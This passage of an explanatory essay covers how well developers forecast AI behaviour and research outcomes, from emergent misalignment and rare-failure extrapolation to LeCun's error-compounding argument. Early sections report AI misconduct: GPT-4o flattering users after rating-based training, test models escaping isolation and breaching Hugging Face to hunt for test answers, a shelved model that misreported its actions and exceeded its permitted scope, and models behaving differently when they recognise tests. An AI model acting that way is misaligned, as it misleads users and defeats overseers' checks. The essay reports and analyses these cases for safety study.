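Other experiments suggest how simple the change can be. Researchers at Imperial College London fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports, and got malicious answers 40 per cent of the time. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes that later work produced the effect in three families of open models, even with an adjustment that replaces a table of weights W by

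W + uvᵀ,

where u and v are single lists of numbers. For a hidden state h, the added part contributes (v·h)u. It always pushes in the same direction, u, and only the strength of the push varies. It is hard to see how so small an addition could teach a model a whole set of malicious opinions. More likely, it strengthens something the model had already learned.

The same paper cites work that avoids the broad misalignment by adding a training penalty for moving the model's probabilities away from a reference. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule instead and did not find a strong run that was better aligned at a similar training loss. A model can apparently learn the narrow habit without the broad misalignment, but ordinary training doesn't tend to produce that result.

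Zhang and colleagues also come closest to a forecast. They found that a model's internal response to a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. But fitting such a predictor requires scores from models that have already become misaligned. The predictor might show which questions are most at risk, but it would not have revealed that the problem existed.

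### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, which then powered ChatGPT for about 500 million weekly users. The update surprised OpenAI by making the model markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

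The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings; a reward signal is a score that training pushes the model to increase. In an early assessment, OpenAI said the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

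A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.4 and 0.9. If the main signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the frank answer wins by 0.88 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, flattery wins by 0.75 to 0.70. Neither signal has changed, only the balance between them. (OpenAI did not publish its real weights.)

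The results of OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but did not measure it in any of the tests it used to decide on a release. It released the update because of the users' positive reaction, and later called this the wrong decision.

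The trial with users was a weaker check than it looked, because one of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the update had trained the model to improve. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on that measure.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good.

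### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' skill at cyberattacks when the models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A research model that OpenAI used only internally, running with reduced safeguards, was mainly responsible.

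The models seem to have been trying to get a better test result, not to cause damage, though nobody had authorised the means they used. Fortune (2026) reported that they were looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would help them pass the test. METR, a research organisation that investigated the incident, thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored.

The behaviour that led to the Hugging Face breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments and failed to act on them. OpenAI concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment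 as of security.

Outsiders can check only part of this history. METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, according to a second report by Fortune (2026). The account of the earlier warnings comes from OpenAI itself.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) lists escapes at Anthropic and Meta similar to OpenAI's, and 19 unauthorised actions that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded while testing models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A model can do harm while its developers are still testing it, so a check just before release comes too late. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

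### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Two months later, testing did catch a problem before release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the task it had permission for, without checking back.

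According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the new model was better than its predecessor at finishing tasks without giving up early. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to make an agent push through obstacles while keeping it within its permitted scope. That suggests a trade-off between persistence and staying within scope, but OpenAI still had to investigate what had caused the decline.

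The tests detected the behaviour, but nobody had predicted it from the training plan, so OpenAI learned of it only after paying to train the model. Detection was enough for customers, because the company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead of that model. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) adds that OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access.

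### Were these failures foreseeable?

Researchers had described the pattern behind the Hugging Face incident a decade earlier. They call it reward hacking, which is when a system finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Olah and colleagues published in 2016, describes a hypothetical cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess and therefore disables its vision. That year, OpenAI also described a program that played a boat-racing game. It learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly, which earned more points than finishing the race.

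Sycophancy had a clear precedent too. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) showed that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Anyone who knew that result had reason to worry about training a model on users' ratings.

In both cases, developers could therefore have foreseen the kind of failure, but not when it would happen or what form it would take. OpenAI could not have learned from anything written in 2016 which weakness its agents would find, or that they would find it in the summer of 2026. Many precautions require knowing only the kind of failure, just as an architect plans fire exits without knowing where a fire will start. OpenAI had tried to isolate its tests from the internet, but it misjudged whether the isolation would hold, a question on which it had two months of evidence.

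Emergent misalignment was much less foreseeable. The closest earlier idea was probably the "Waluigi effect", from a 2023 LessWrong post, in which training a model to behave well also makes the opposite character easier to bring out. But Evans reports that the misalignment also appears in base models, which have not had that training, so the idea did not identify the cause.

Betley and colleagues also collected rare evidence on how surprising their result was. Before publishing, they showed researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

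The timing of that survey matters because people who know an outcome tend to think it was obvious. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. Those told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it more likely than those who were not told. A similar bias could affect anyone who now reads about a tester's unease or an alert in May.

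To judge whether those warnings deserved more attention, we would need to know how often testers raised similar ones about updates that caused no problems. GPT-4o received five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in its first year. Testers' unease would be a poor guide if they had felt it about all five and only one went badly, but an excellent guide if they had felt it only about the one that did. OpenAI doesn't say which is closer to the truth.

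Lists of surprising behaviours leave out the times developers were right, because a model that behaves as expected is rarely reported. Warnings that never came true also tend to be forgotten, which makes the people whose warnings did come true look better at predicting than they were. These cases therefore show that developers can be badly wrong, but not how often. To measure that, developers would have to record what they expect of each new model before testing it, then publish both the correct and the incorrect predictions.

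### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

Testing misses some failures only because they are rare. A company may test a model on a thousand prompts and then deploy it to answer billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the risk of failure at that larger scale, even when every answer in the test was harmless.

Their starting point is that a prompt that gets a refusal today may get a harmful answer on the thousandth try. Each prompt therefore has its own probability of producing the behaviour, which researchers can measure by sampling many answers or, for one particular harmful text, by computing its probability directly. Let Q(n) be the level that only the riskiest one prompt in n reaches. For large n, the researchers assume

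−ln Q(n) = C/n^k,

where C and k are constants. They fit these to the ten riskiest prompts in the test and extend the line. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood.

Suppose the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. If Q is that chance, −ln Q falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, the riskiest prompt in 10,000 will get a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts, with one answer to each, would probably produce no harmful answers.

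Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using versions of Claude from 2024. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and 86 per cent of the time when extrapolating from 900 prompts to 90,000.

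The forecasts were off by 1.7 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 50. If 72 per cent of them were off by at most one power of ten, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. Most of these errors concerned tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. Underestimating the risk is the more dangerous mistake, and the method did so in 34 per cent of cases. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts, not just the riskiest, underestimated it in 72 per cent.

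In a more realistic trial, the researchers sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key piece of harmful information. They correctly predicted 75 per cent of the time whether the riskiest prompt would produce that information in more than half of its attempts. They also forecast how often a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving actions under different standing instructions, and their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. That test used artificial multiple-choice questions, so it may be a poor guide to what an agent would do.

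The largest extrapolation was a factor of 1,000, much smaller than the jump from a test to billions of prompts. Like simpler estimates from random samples, the method can also fail if attackers change their prompts. Developers also have to decide which behaviour to measure before they can use the method. It could have estimated how often the April update would flatter users, but only if OpenAI had already been measuring flattery.

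### Tests that resemble real use

Developers can make test prompts more representative by taking them from real work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulating deployment with employees' requests to Codex, the company's coding agent. These requests are probably more like customers' requests than invented prompts are, though still not the same.

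Models that recognise tests can behave worse in them than in real use. In a study described in OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that often reason about how they are being evaluated respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the tests were more useful for ranking models than for predicting how often a given model would misbehave.

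That may become harder as models improve. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. He argues that equal scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. The study of warnings gives some reason to doubt this, because its tests made the models look worse than they were. But it covered one kind of behaviour, and developers would have to compare tests with real use again for each new model to know whether the tests make it look better or worse than it is.

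## How well can people and AI models predict whether a research idea will work?

Researchers usually have more ideas than they can test, and AI agents now propose experiments by the hundred, so people or programs have to guess which ideas are worth testing. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) measured how good such guesses are. The study collected pairs of ideas with known results and asked experts and language models which idea in each pair had worked better.

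Each pair of ideas came from a single published paper. For example, a paper might have compared two methods of getting a model past its safety training. The better idea was the one that won on more of the paper's benchmarks, or standard tests. The judges read a summary of each idea with the results left out.

In the comparison with people, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs in language processing, with five researchers to a topic, and spent about nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote was right for 22 pairs, or 48.9 per cent. The AI system was right for 29, or 64.4 per cent. It combined a version of GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 other pairs, with a program that found related papers and summarised them. (The best expert on each topic did better, with a combined 60.0 per cent, but Wen and colleagues picked those experts by their scores on the same pairs, which flatters them.)

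### What guessing would score

Tossing a coin for each pair would give the right answer about half the time, so the experts' vote did no better than guessing. The experts also agreed with one another surprisingly little. On average, 75.1 per cent of individual answers matched the majority answer for that pair, but five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69 per cent of the time, because each person's vote helps decide the majority.

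Luck matters a lot with only 45 pairs. Coin tosses would get 29 or more right about 4 per cent of the time, and a panel with a true accuracy of 60 per cent would get 22 or fewer right about 9 per cent of the time. The AI system's score on the full test set, 77 per cent of 1,585 pairs, is better evidence because luck can't explain it.

The chance level is harder to determine for a language model. Models often pick whichever idea comes first, so Wen and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders and counted the answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. Under this rule, a model that picked at random each time would score 25 per cent, one that always picked the first idea would score zero, and one that picked an idea at random but kept to it in both orders would score 50. GPT-4.1 scored about 52 per cent without fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues call that no better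 than guessing, but under their own rule it may be considerably better.

### Ideas that nobody published

Published papers are a biased sample of research ideas. Most ideas that fail never reach a journal or conference, and the older methods used for comparison in a paper were also good enough to publish. Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so a method sometimes wins partly because more effort went into it. A research group choosing among its own untested ideas faces many more outright failures than published papers show.

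A system could also do well on published pairs by identifying the paper's new method and predicting that it would win. Wen and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had won. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not lead the system to choose them.

They also tested the system on 33 pairs that had never appeared in public, each comparing a new idea with an existing method. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system was right for 21 pairs, or 63.6 per cent, a score that coin tosses would equal or beat about 8 per cent of the time. Coin tosses are also too low a baseline if one side usually wins. If two-thirds of the new ideas had lost, for example, always picking the existing method would have scored 67 per cent.

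*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, May 2026) tested whether small models can learn the same skill, using 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of methods in language processing. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters chose correctly in 77.1 per cent of the test pairs, again counting only answers that were right in both orders. GPT-5, without fine-tuning, scored 61.1 per cent.

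The test ideas were new to the small model, but they came from the same years and rankings as its training examples, so it could have learned which kinds of method tend to win in those rankings. On 705 pairs from other fields, such as speech synthesis and predicting the properties of molecules, the best of the trained models scored 49.1 per cent and GPT-5 scored 46.0.

Whether 49.1 per cent is better than guessing depends on how often the model answered consistently. On the main test, the trained models did so for more than 85 per cent of pairs. If the same was true here, the model was right on at most 58 per cent of the pairs it answered consistently, which would suggest that little of its skill carried over to new fields.

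It did better on Wen and colleagues' pairs, scoring 67.5 per cent. But its explanations became superficial during training. It sometimes chose an idea for being "more recent" when neither summary gave a date.

### Predicting how much an idea will help

Choosing between two ideas doesn't require forecasting how much either will help, but a research group needs that forecast before paying for a run. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues asked language models for such forecasts in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026). Three models proposed 288 changes to working programs for eight tasks from past data-science competitions, such as identifying dog breeds or estimating taxi fares. The same models then made the changes and ran the programs. After excluding failed runs and unusable forecasts, the researchers had 269 ideas to analyse.

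Five current models were given each program, its score and the proposed change, and forecast the new score. Because the tasks use different scales, Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the changes on that task. They then fitted a straight line to the forecasts and results and computed R², the share of the variation in the results that the line explains. R² is 1 if every point lies on the line and 0 if the line explains none of the variation.

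| Model | R² | Direction correct |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

Only about 43 per cent of the ideas improved the score, so always predicting "worse" would have been right about the direction up to 57 per cent of the time. The results also varied widely by task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but 0.39 on the dog-breed task. In one dog-breed experiment, it predicted that a tenfold increase in a setting that keeps the weights small would lower the score by 1.3 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.0.

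An R² of 0.49 is more useful than it sounds. For a straight line, R² is the square of the correlation r, so r is 0.7. Let p be an idea's forecast and g its actual gain, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. If p and g together follow a bell curve, as Bansal and colleagues assume, then

g = r × p + error,

where the error averages zero and is unrelated to p. Among 16 ideas, the highest forecast will be about 1.77 standard deviations above average. The actual gain of that idea will average 0.7 × 1.77, or 1.24. The gain of the truly best idea will average 1.77, so the model's favourite delivers 70 per cent of it. The same ratio holds for any number of ideas.

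These gains are relative to the average idea, which may itself lower the score. If the average idea lowers it by half a standard deviation, the best of the 16 raises it by 1.27 standard deviations and the model's choice by 0.74, or 58 per cent as much. The calculation also assumes that the ideas' effects follow a bell curve, but in the experiment most ideas changed the score little and a few changed it a great deal.

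Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2 on average. But any forecaster with incomplete information should underestimate large effects by this measure, because they are partly due to luck that nobody could foresee.

To plan with these forecasts, a research group needs to know what result to expect from a given forecast. For Opus 5.5, the line predicting forecasts from results had a slope of 0.61. The slope for predicting results from forecasts is R² divided by that, 0.49/0.61, or about 0.8. So when Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of one standard deviation, the actual gain averaged about 0.8 standard deviations. For the other models, the average was between 0.6 and 0.7. A group that relies on these forecasts should therefore shrink them a little.

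The tasks were small, and no program could run for longer than 15 minutes. Bansal and colleagues also asked for half of the ideas to look reasonable but make the score worse. That probably made forecasting easier, since a model can get credit for telling bad ideas from good ones, whereas a research group wants to rank ideas that are all meant to help. If the variation that Opus 5.5 can predict were halved and its errors stayed the same, R² would fall to 0.32 and the expected share of the best gain to 57 per cent. On the other hand, each program ran only once, so some of the measured forecasting error is random variation in the results. Four of the five researchers work for Autolab AI, a company in this field, though the team has released the data for others to check.

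### What past experiments add

Bansal and colleagues tested models without any record of earlier experiments on the task. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that such records help a great deal, based on 2,653 experiments on real language models, most of them at Amazon. The study measured how well Claude Opus 5 could rank untested changes, using a correlation that is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. Across five research projects, the correlation averaged 0.51 without records and 0.77 when the model could read the results of earlier experiments from the same project.

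One project compared 13 models. The weakest model given records had a higher correlation (0.64) than the strongest model without them (0.62). Making Opus 5 reason for much longer raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while giving it records raised the correlation to 0.89 even with the least reasoning. The researchers recommend keeping the results of experiments that brought no improvement, which groups seldom publish.

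### Running a small trial first

A group can also run a short trial of an idea before deciding. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) compared such trials with judgement alone, using 1,000 pairs of programs written by AI agents and excluding near-ties. Leading models that only read the plans, the code and earlier results picked the better program in 65 to 69 per cent of pairs. (In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got 61.5 per cent on a larger set of similar comparisons.) When an agent could first run trials for five minutes, accuracy rose to 78.5 per cent. It reached 82.8 per cent with thirty minutes and 84.0 per cent with four hours, so most of the improvement came in the first five minutes.

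Foster and colleagues then gave a research agent 24 hours on one GPU for each of 20 tasks. On a scale where 1 equals the best published result, the agent averaged 0.684 when it chose among its ideas at random, 0.711 when a model judged them first and 0.729 with five-minute trials. It averaged 0.748 when it ran every idea in full at each step and kept the best, without counting the extra time. The trials therefore achieved about 70 per cent of the possible improvement over random choice, although they slowed the agent down in the early hours. The differences are only just statistically significant.

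Researchers test training data on small models to predict which data will be better for large ones. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of 14 sizes on each of 25 text collections. For about 80 per cent of the pairs of collections, the one that produced the better model at 150 million parameters also did so at a billion. Because they increased the amount of text in proportion to model size, training the smaller model took only about 2 per cent as much computation as training the larger one.

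The accuracy of these choices depended on the test. On ARC Easy, a school-science test, the scores of models trained with a tiny fraction of the computation were enough to separate good collections from bad ones, but the yes-or-no test BoolQ was almost useless until the models reached full size. A test is informative only if scores differ more between collections than between random seeds. Measuring the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer often helped. On two programming tests that were too hard for the small models, this raised the share of correct choices from roughly chance to 80 per cent.

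### When the ranking reverses

Small trials mislead if the option that does better at a small size does worse at a large one. Suppose a small model has a loss of 3.0 on collection A, of which 1.0 would disappear with unlimited size. On collection B its loss is 3.1, of which 1.3 would disappear. If every tenfold increase in size halves the part that can disappear, the losses at ten times the size are 2.50 for A and 2.45 for B, and B's lead grows as size increases further.

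Magnusson and colleagues often saw such crossings, though random variation makes the real ones hard to identify. None of the eight methods they tried for fitting a trend across several model sizes chose better than ranking the collections at one small size with the same amount of computation, even though a fitted trend could in principle reveal a crossing in advance.

Rankings can also reverse when the size stays the same and only the learning rate changes. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, explain this by looking at a single training step. With a learning rate η, the step changes the loss on test text by approximately

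−aη + bη²,

where a measures how well the direction of the step suits the test text, and b depends on the curvature of the loss. Let a be 3 and b be 10 for one collection, and 2.5 and 4 for another. At a learning rate of 0.05, the first lowers the loss by more, 0.125 against 0.115. At 0.1, the second does, 0.21 against 0.20.

Developers usually find the best learning rate for a large run after they have chosen the data. A small trial at one fixed rate may therefore reject a collection that would have won with settings tuned for it. When small models were trained at a standard learning rate, the resulting ranking of 23 collections had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from large models tuned for each collection. When the small models were trained at much lower rates, the correlation rose above 0.92. *DataDecide* used fixed settings, which the researchers criticise, so its 80 per cent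 figure may not apply to carefully tuned models. Neither team tested models with more than a billion parameters.

A trial can also fail because it leaves out something the idea needs. Foster and colleagues' agents chose less accurately when they removed the learning-rate schedule to save time. An improvement found in one project may also already be part of another. In the Amazon experiments, based on records from other projects, a variant of the training method Muon looked likely to help a model called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 had predicted almost exactly this result without seeing any records, so judgement can sometimes correct a trial or a track record.

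### Dividing a research budget

The bell-curve model can show roughly how a group might combine these methods. Suppose the group has 100 ideas and enough compute for four full runs. Judgement takes almost no compute and has a correlation of 0.5 with the true gains. A small trial has a correlation of 0.8 and takes 2 per cent of the compute of a full run. These values are close to the results above, but the calculation also assumes that the errors in judgement and in trials are unrelated and that a full run shows an idea's true gain.

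| Plan | Average gain of the best idea found |
|---|---|
| Full runs of four random ideas | 1.0 |
| Judge all 100, then full runs of the top four | 2.0 |
| Small trials of all 100, then full runs of the top two | 2.2 |
| Judge all 100, small trials of the better half, then full runs of the top three | 2.3 |

The gains are in standard deviations above the average idea, and the best of 100 ideas averages 2.5. Even weak judgement doubles the gain from random choice. The last three plans are close enough that other assumptions could change their order. If each trial used 10 per cent as much of the budget as a full run, trying all 100 ideas would take more than twice the whole budget. The group would have to use judgement to cut the list to 20 to leave enough for two full runs.

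Judgement this weak is good enough to remove the worst ideas but not to pick the best one. In this example, discarding the lower half of the list would lose the best idea about 8 per cent of the time, and keeping only the top ten would lose it about half the time. After the first cut, researchers should do most of the sorting with small trials. Each trial should use a low or individually tuned learning rate and include every part of the method that the idea depends on.

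The group should also keep enough money for more than one full run, because the idea that does best in small trials may not do best at full size. Some ideas can't be tested fairly at small scale, such as a remedy for a fault that only large models have. The group then has to rely on judgement alone, and a forecast with a correlation of 0.5 is a poor reason to spend the whole budget on one such idea.

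The group would also benefit from testing a few randomly chosen ideas that the judge rejected. Otherwise it won't find out how many good ideas it is throwing away, and its records will contain only the kinds of idea the judge approves.

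## How have arguments that an approach is a dead end turned out?

Experts also judge whole approaches, and more is at stake than when they predict whether a single research idea will work. If enough people believe an approach is a dead end, money and students go elsewhere for years. The best-known arguments that an approach is a dead end combine something true, often a correct piece of mathematics, with a premise that nobody had proved.

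### Two older cases

In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of networks with a single layer of adjustable weights. Such a network adds up its weighted inputs and outputs "yes" if the total exceeds a threshold. It can't output "yes" when exactly one of two inputs is on and "no" otherwise. If the weights are a and b and the threshold is c, then a and b must both exceed c, because each input alone must produce a "yes". With both inputs off, the total is zero and the output must be "no", so c can't be negative. But then a + b also exceeds c, and the network wrongly outputs "yes" when both inputs are on.

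A second layer solves the problem, because one neuron can detect "at least one input", another can detect "both", and the output can subtract the second from the first. Yet many people took the book as a verdict on neural networks in general. According to the course notes *Minsky and Papert's Analysis*, the theorems were correct, but the field's reading of them led it to abandon such networks almost completely for over a decade. Minsky and Papert had encouraged that reading by writing that they expected the extension to more layers to be sterile, though they called this an intuitive judgement. At the time, nobody had a good general method for training several layers. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) calls this problem a "reverse salient", a part of the front that lags behind the rest. In 1986, David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams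 popularised a training method that works backwards from the output, which developers still use. The theorem remains true, but the premise that extra layers would not help turned out to be false.

The second case concerns overfitting. Statisticians long taught that a model with more parameters than data points would fit the noise in its training data and do badly on new examples. They assumed that a curve with enough freedom to pass through every point would swing wildly in between. Experiments confirmed part of this: error on new examples often rises as a model becomes just large enough to fit its training data exactly. But in still larger models the error falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named this pattern double descent in 2019. When a model has many more parameters than it needs, countless settings fit the data exactly, and ordinary training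 tends to find a fairly smooth one. So an exact fit need not be a bad one. (Large language models such as Chinchilla often have far fewer parameters than training tokens, so the old warning would hardly have applied to them.)

### LeCun's argument about accumulating errors

The most quoted argument against today's language models comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for many years the chief AI scientist at Meta. In the slides for a talk at Harvard, LeCun (2024) calls models that write one token at a time "doomed". Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If every token carries the same risk, independently of the others, and the answer can never return to the correct set, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

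P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

With e = 0.001, the chance that a 1,000-token answer is correct is 0.999^1000, or about 37 per cent. For a 10,000-token answer, it is about one in 22,000. The chance halves roughly every 0.69/e tokens, or about every 700 tokens here. LeCun concludes that nobody can make such models factual or controllable.

Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and they solve hard problems more often as a result. If the formula described real models, long answers would nearly always be wrong. The algebra is correct, so the error must be in the premises. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (2026) makes the same point and questions whether the formula describes the agents people use.

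If the risk of error varies between tokens but the average stays the same, a correct answer becomes slightly less likely. As an earlier section described, the choices that change an answer tend to occur at a few branch points. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 tokens each carry a 5 per cent risk and the others carry none. The average risk is still 0.001 per token, and the chance of a correct answer is 0.95^20, or 36 per cent, compared with 37 per cent when every token carries the same risk.

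The assumption that errors are independent matters far more. Sawtell-Rickson notes in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (2025) that LeCun himself called it a strong assumption. Suppose a model has an error rate of 1 per cent per token on the tenth of questions that are too hard for it, and makes no errors on the rest. Its average error rate is again 0.001, but 90 per cent of its 1,000-token answers are correct.

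Real failures cluster in this way. METR tests AI agents on tasks that it has also timed people doing. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. It failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the runs had been independent.

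The premise that an answer can't recover is also false for many tasks. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points out that a model can write down a wrong answer, notice the mistake and correct it, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. A small change to LeCun's calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that an answer that has gone wrong has a chance c of recovering at each token. In a long answer, the probability of being right then settles at

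c/(c + e),

however long the answer is. With e = 0.001 and c = 0.01, that is 91 per cent. With c = 0 it is zero, as LeCun argued.

A model can recover from a mistake only if it notices the mistake and can undo it. LeCun's formula is therefore still a reasonable guide to a series of irreversible actions, such as payments.

### Errors on long, simple tasks

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the premises on a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, even the best had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

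The models also became less accurate as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of mistakes. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more mistakes the history contained, the more mistakes the models made, and larger models were just as prone to this.

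This also violates independence, but it hurts the models by making recovery harder. It doesn't lower their chance of a flawless run, since the first mistake has already ruled that out. Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they did not refer back to those answers.

In another test, Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list of numbers a model could add up in one go with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Large models that answered directly reached six at most. Claude 4 Sonnet, which reasons first, reached 432, and GPT-5 reached 2,176. If the errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one mistake in 10,000 additions.

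The formula itself places no lower limit on e, so it can also support optimism. If p is the accuracy of a single step, the longest task that a model completes with probability s has

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

steps. For a success rate of 50 per cent, raising p from 99 to 99.9 per cent lengthens H from 69 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues argue that progress on short tests can therefore look slow while the length of feasible tasks grows quickly. Their own task is artificial, though, and a real project gives an agent many more ways to go wrong than adding up numbers does.

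### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied similar reasoning to METR's results. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. If T is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, its chance of completing a task of length t is

2^(−t/T).

The formula predicts that an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. It also predicts that the task length for 80 per cent success is about a third of T, and the length for 99 per cent about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, T was 59 minutes, so the 80 per cent length should have been 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. Ord thought the good fit suggested that the tasks consist of many steps and that agents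 are bad at recovering when one fails.

He changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that replaced t/T in the formula with (t/T)^k. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. The table compares the two versions of the formula for an agent with a T of 10 hours.

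| Time a person needs | Success with k = 1 | Success with k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 99% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 93% | 84% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 6% | 20% |
| 100 hours | 0.1% | 6% |

The new version is more favourable to agents on very long tasks and less favourable on short ones. But a falling curve of this kind doesn't prove that agents become safer as they work.

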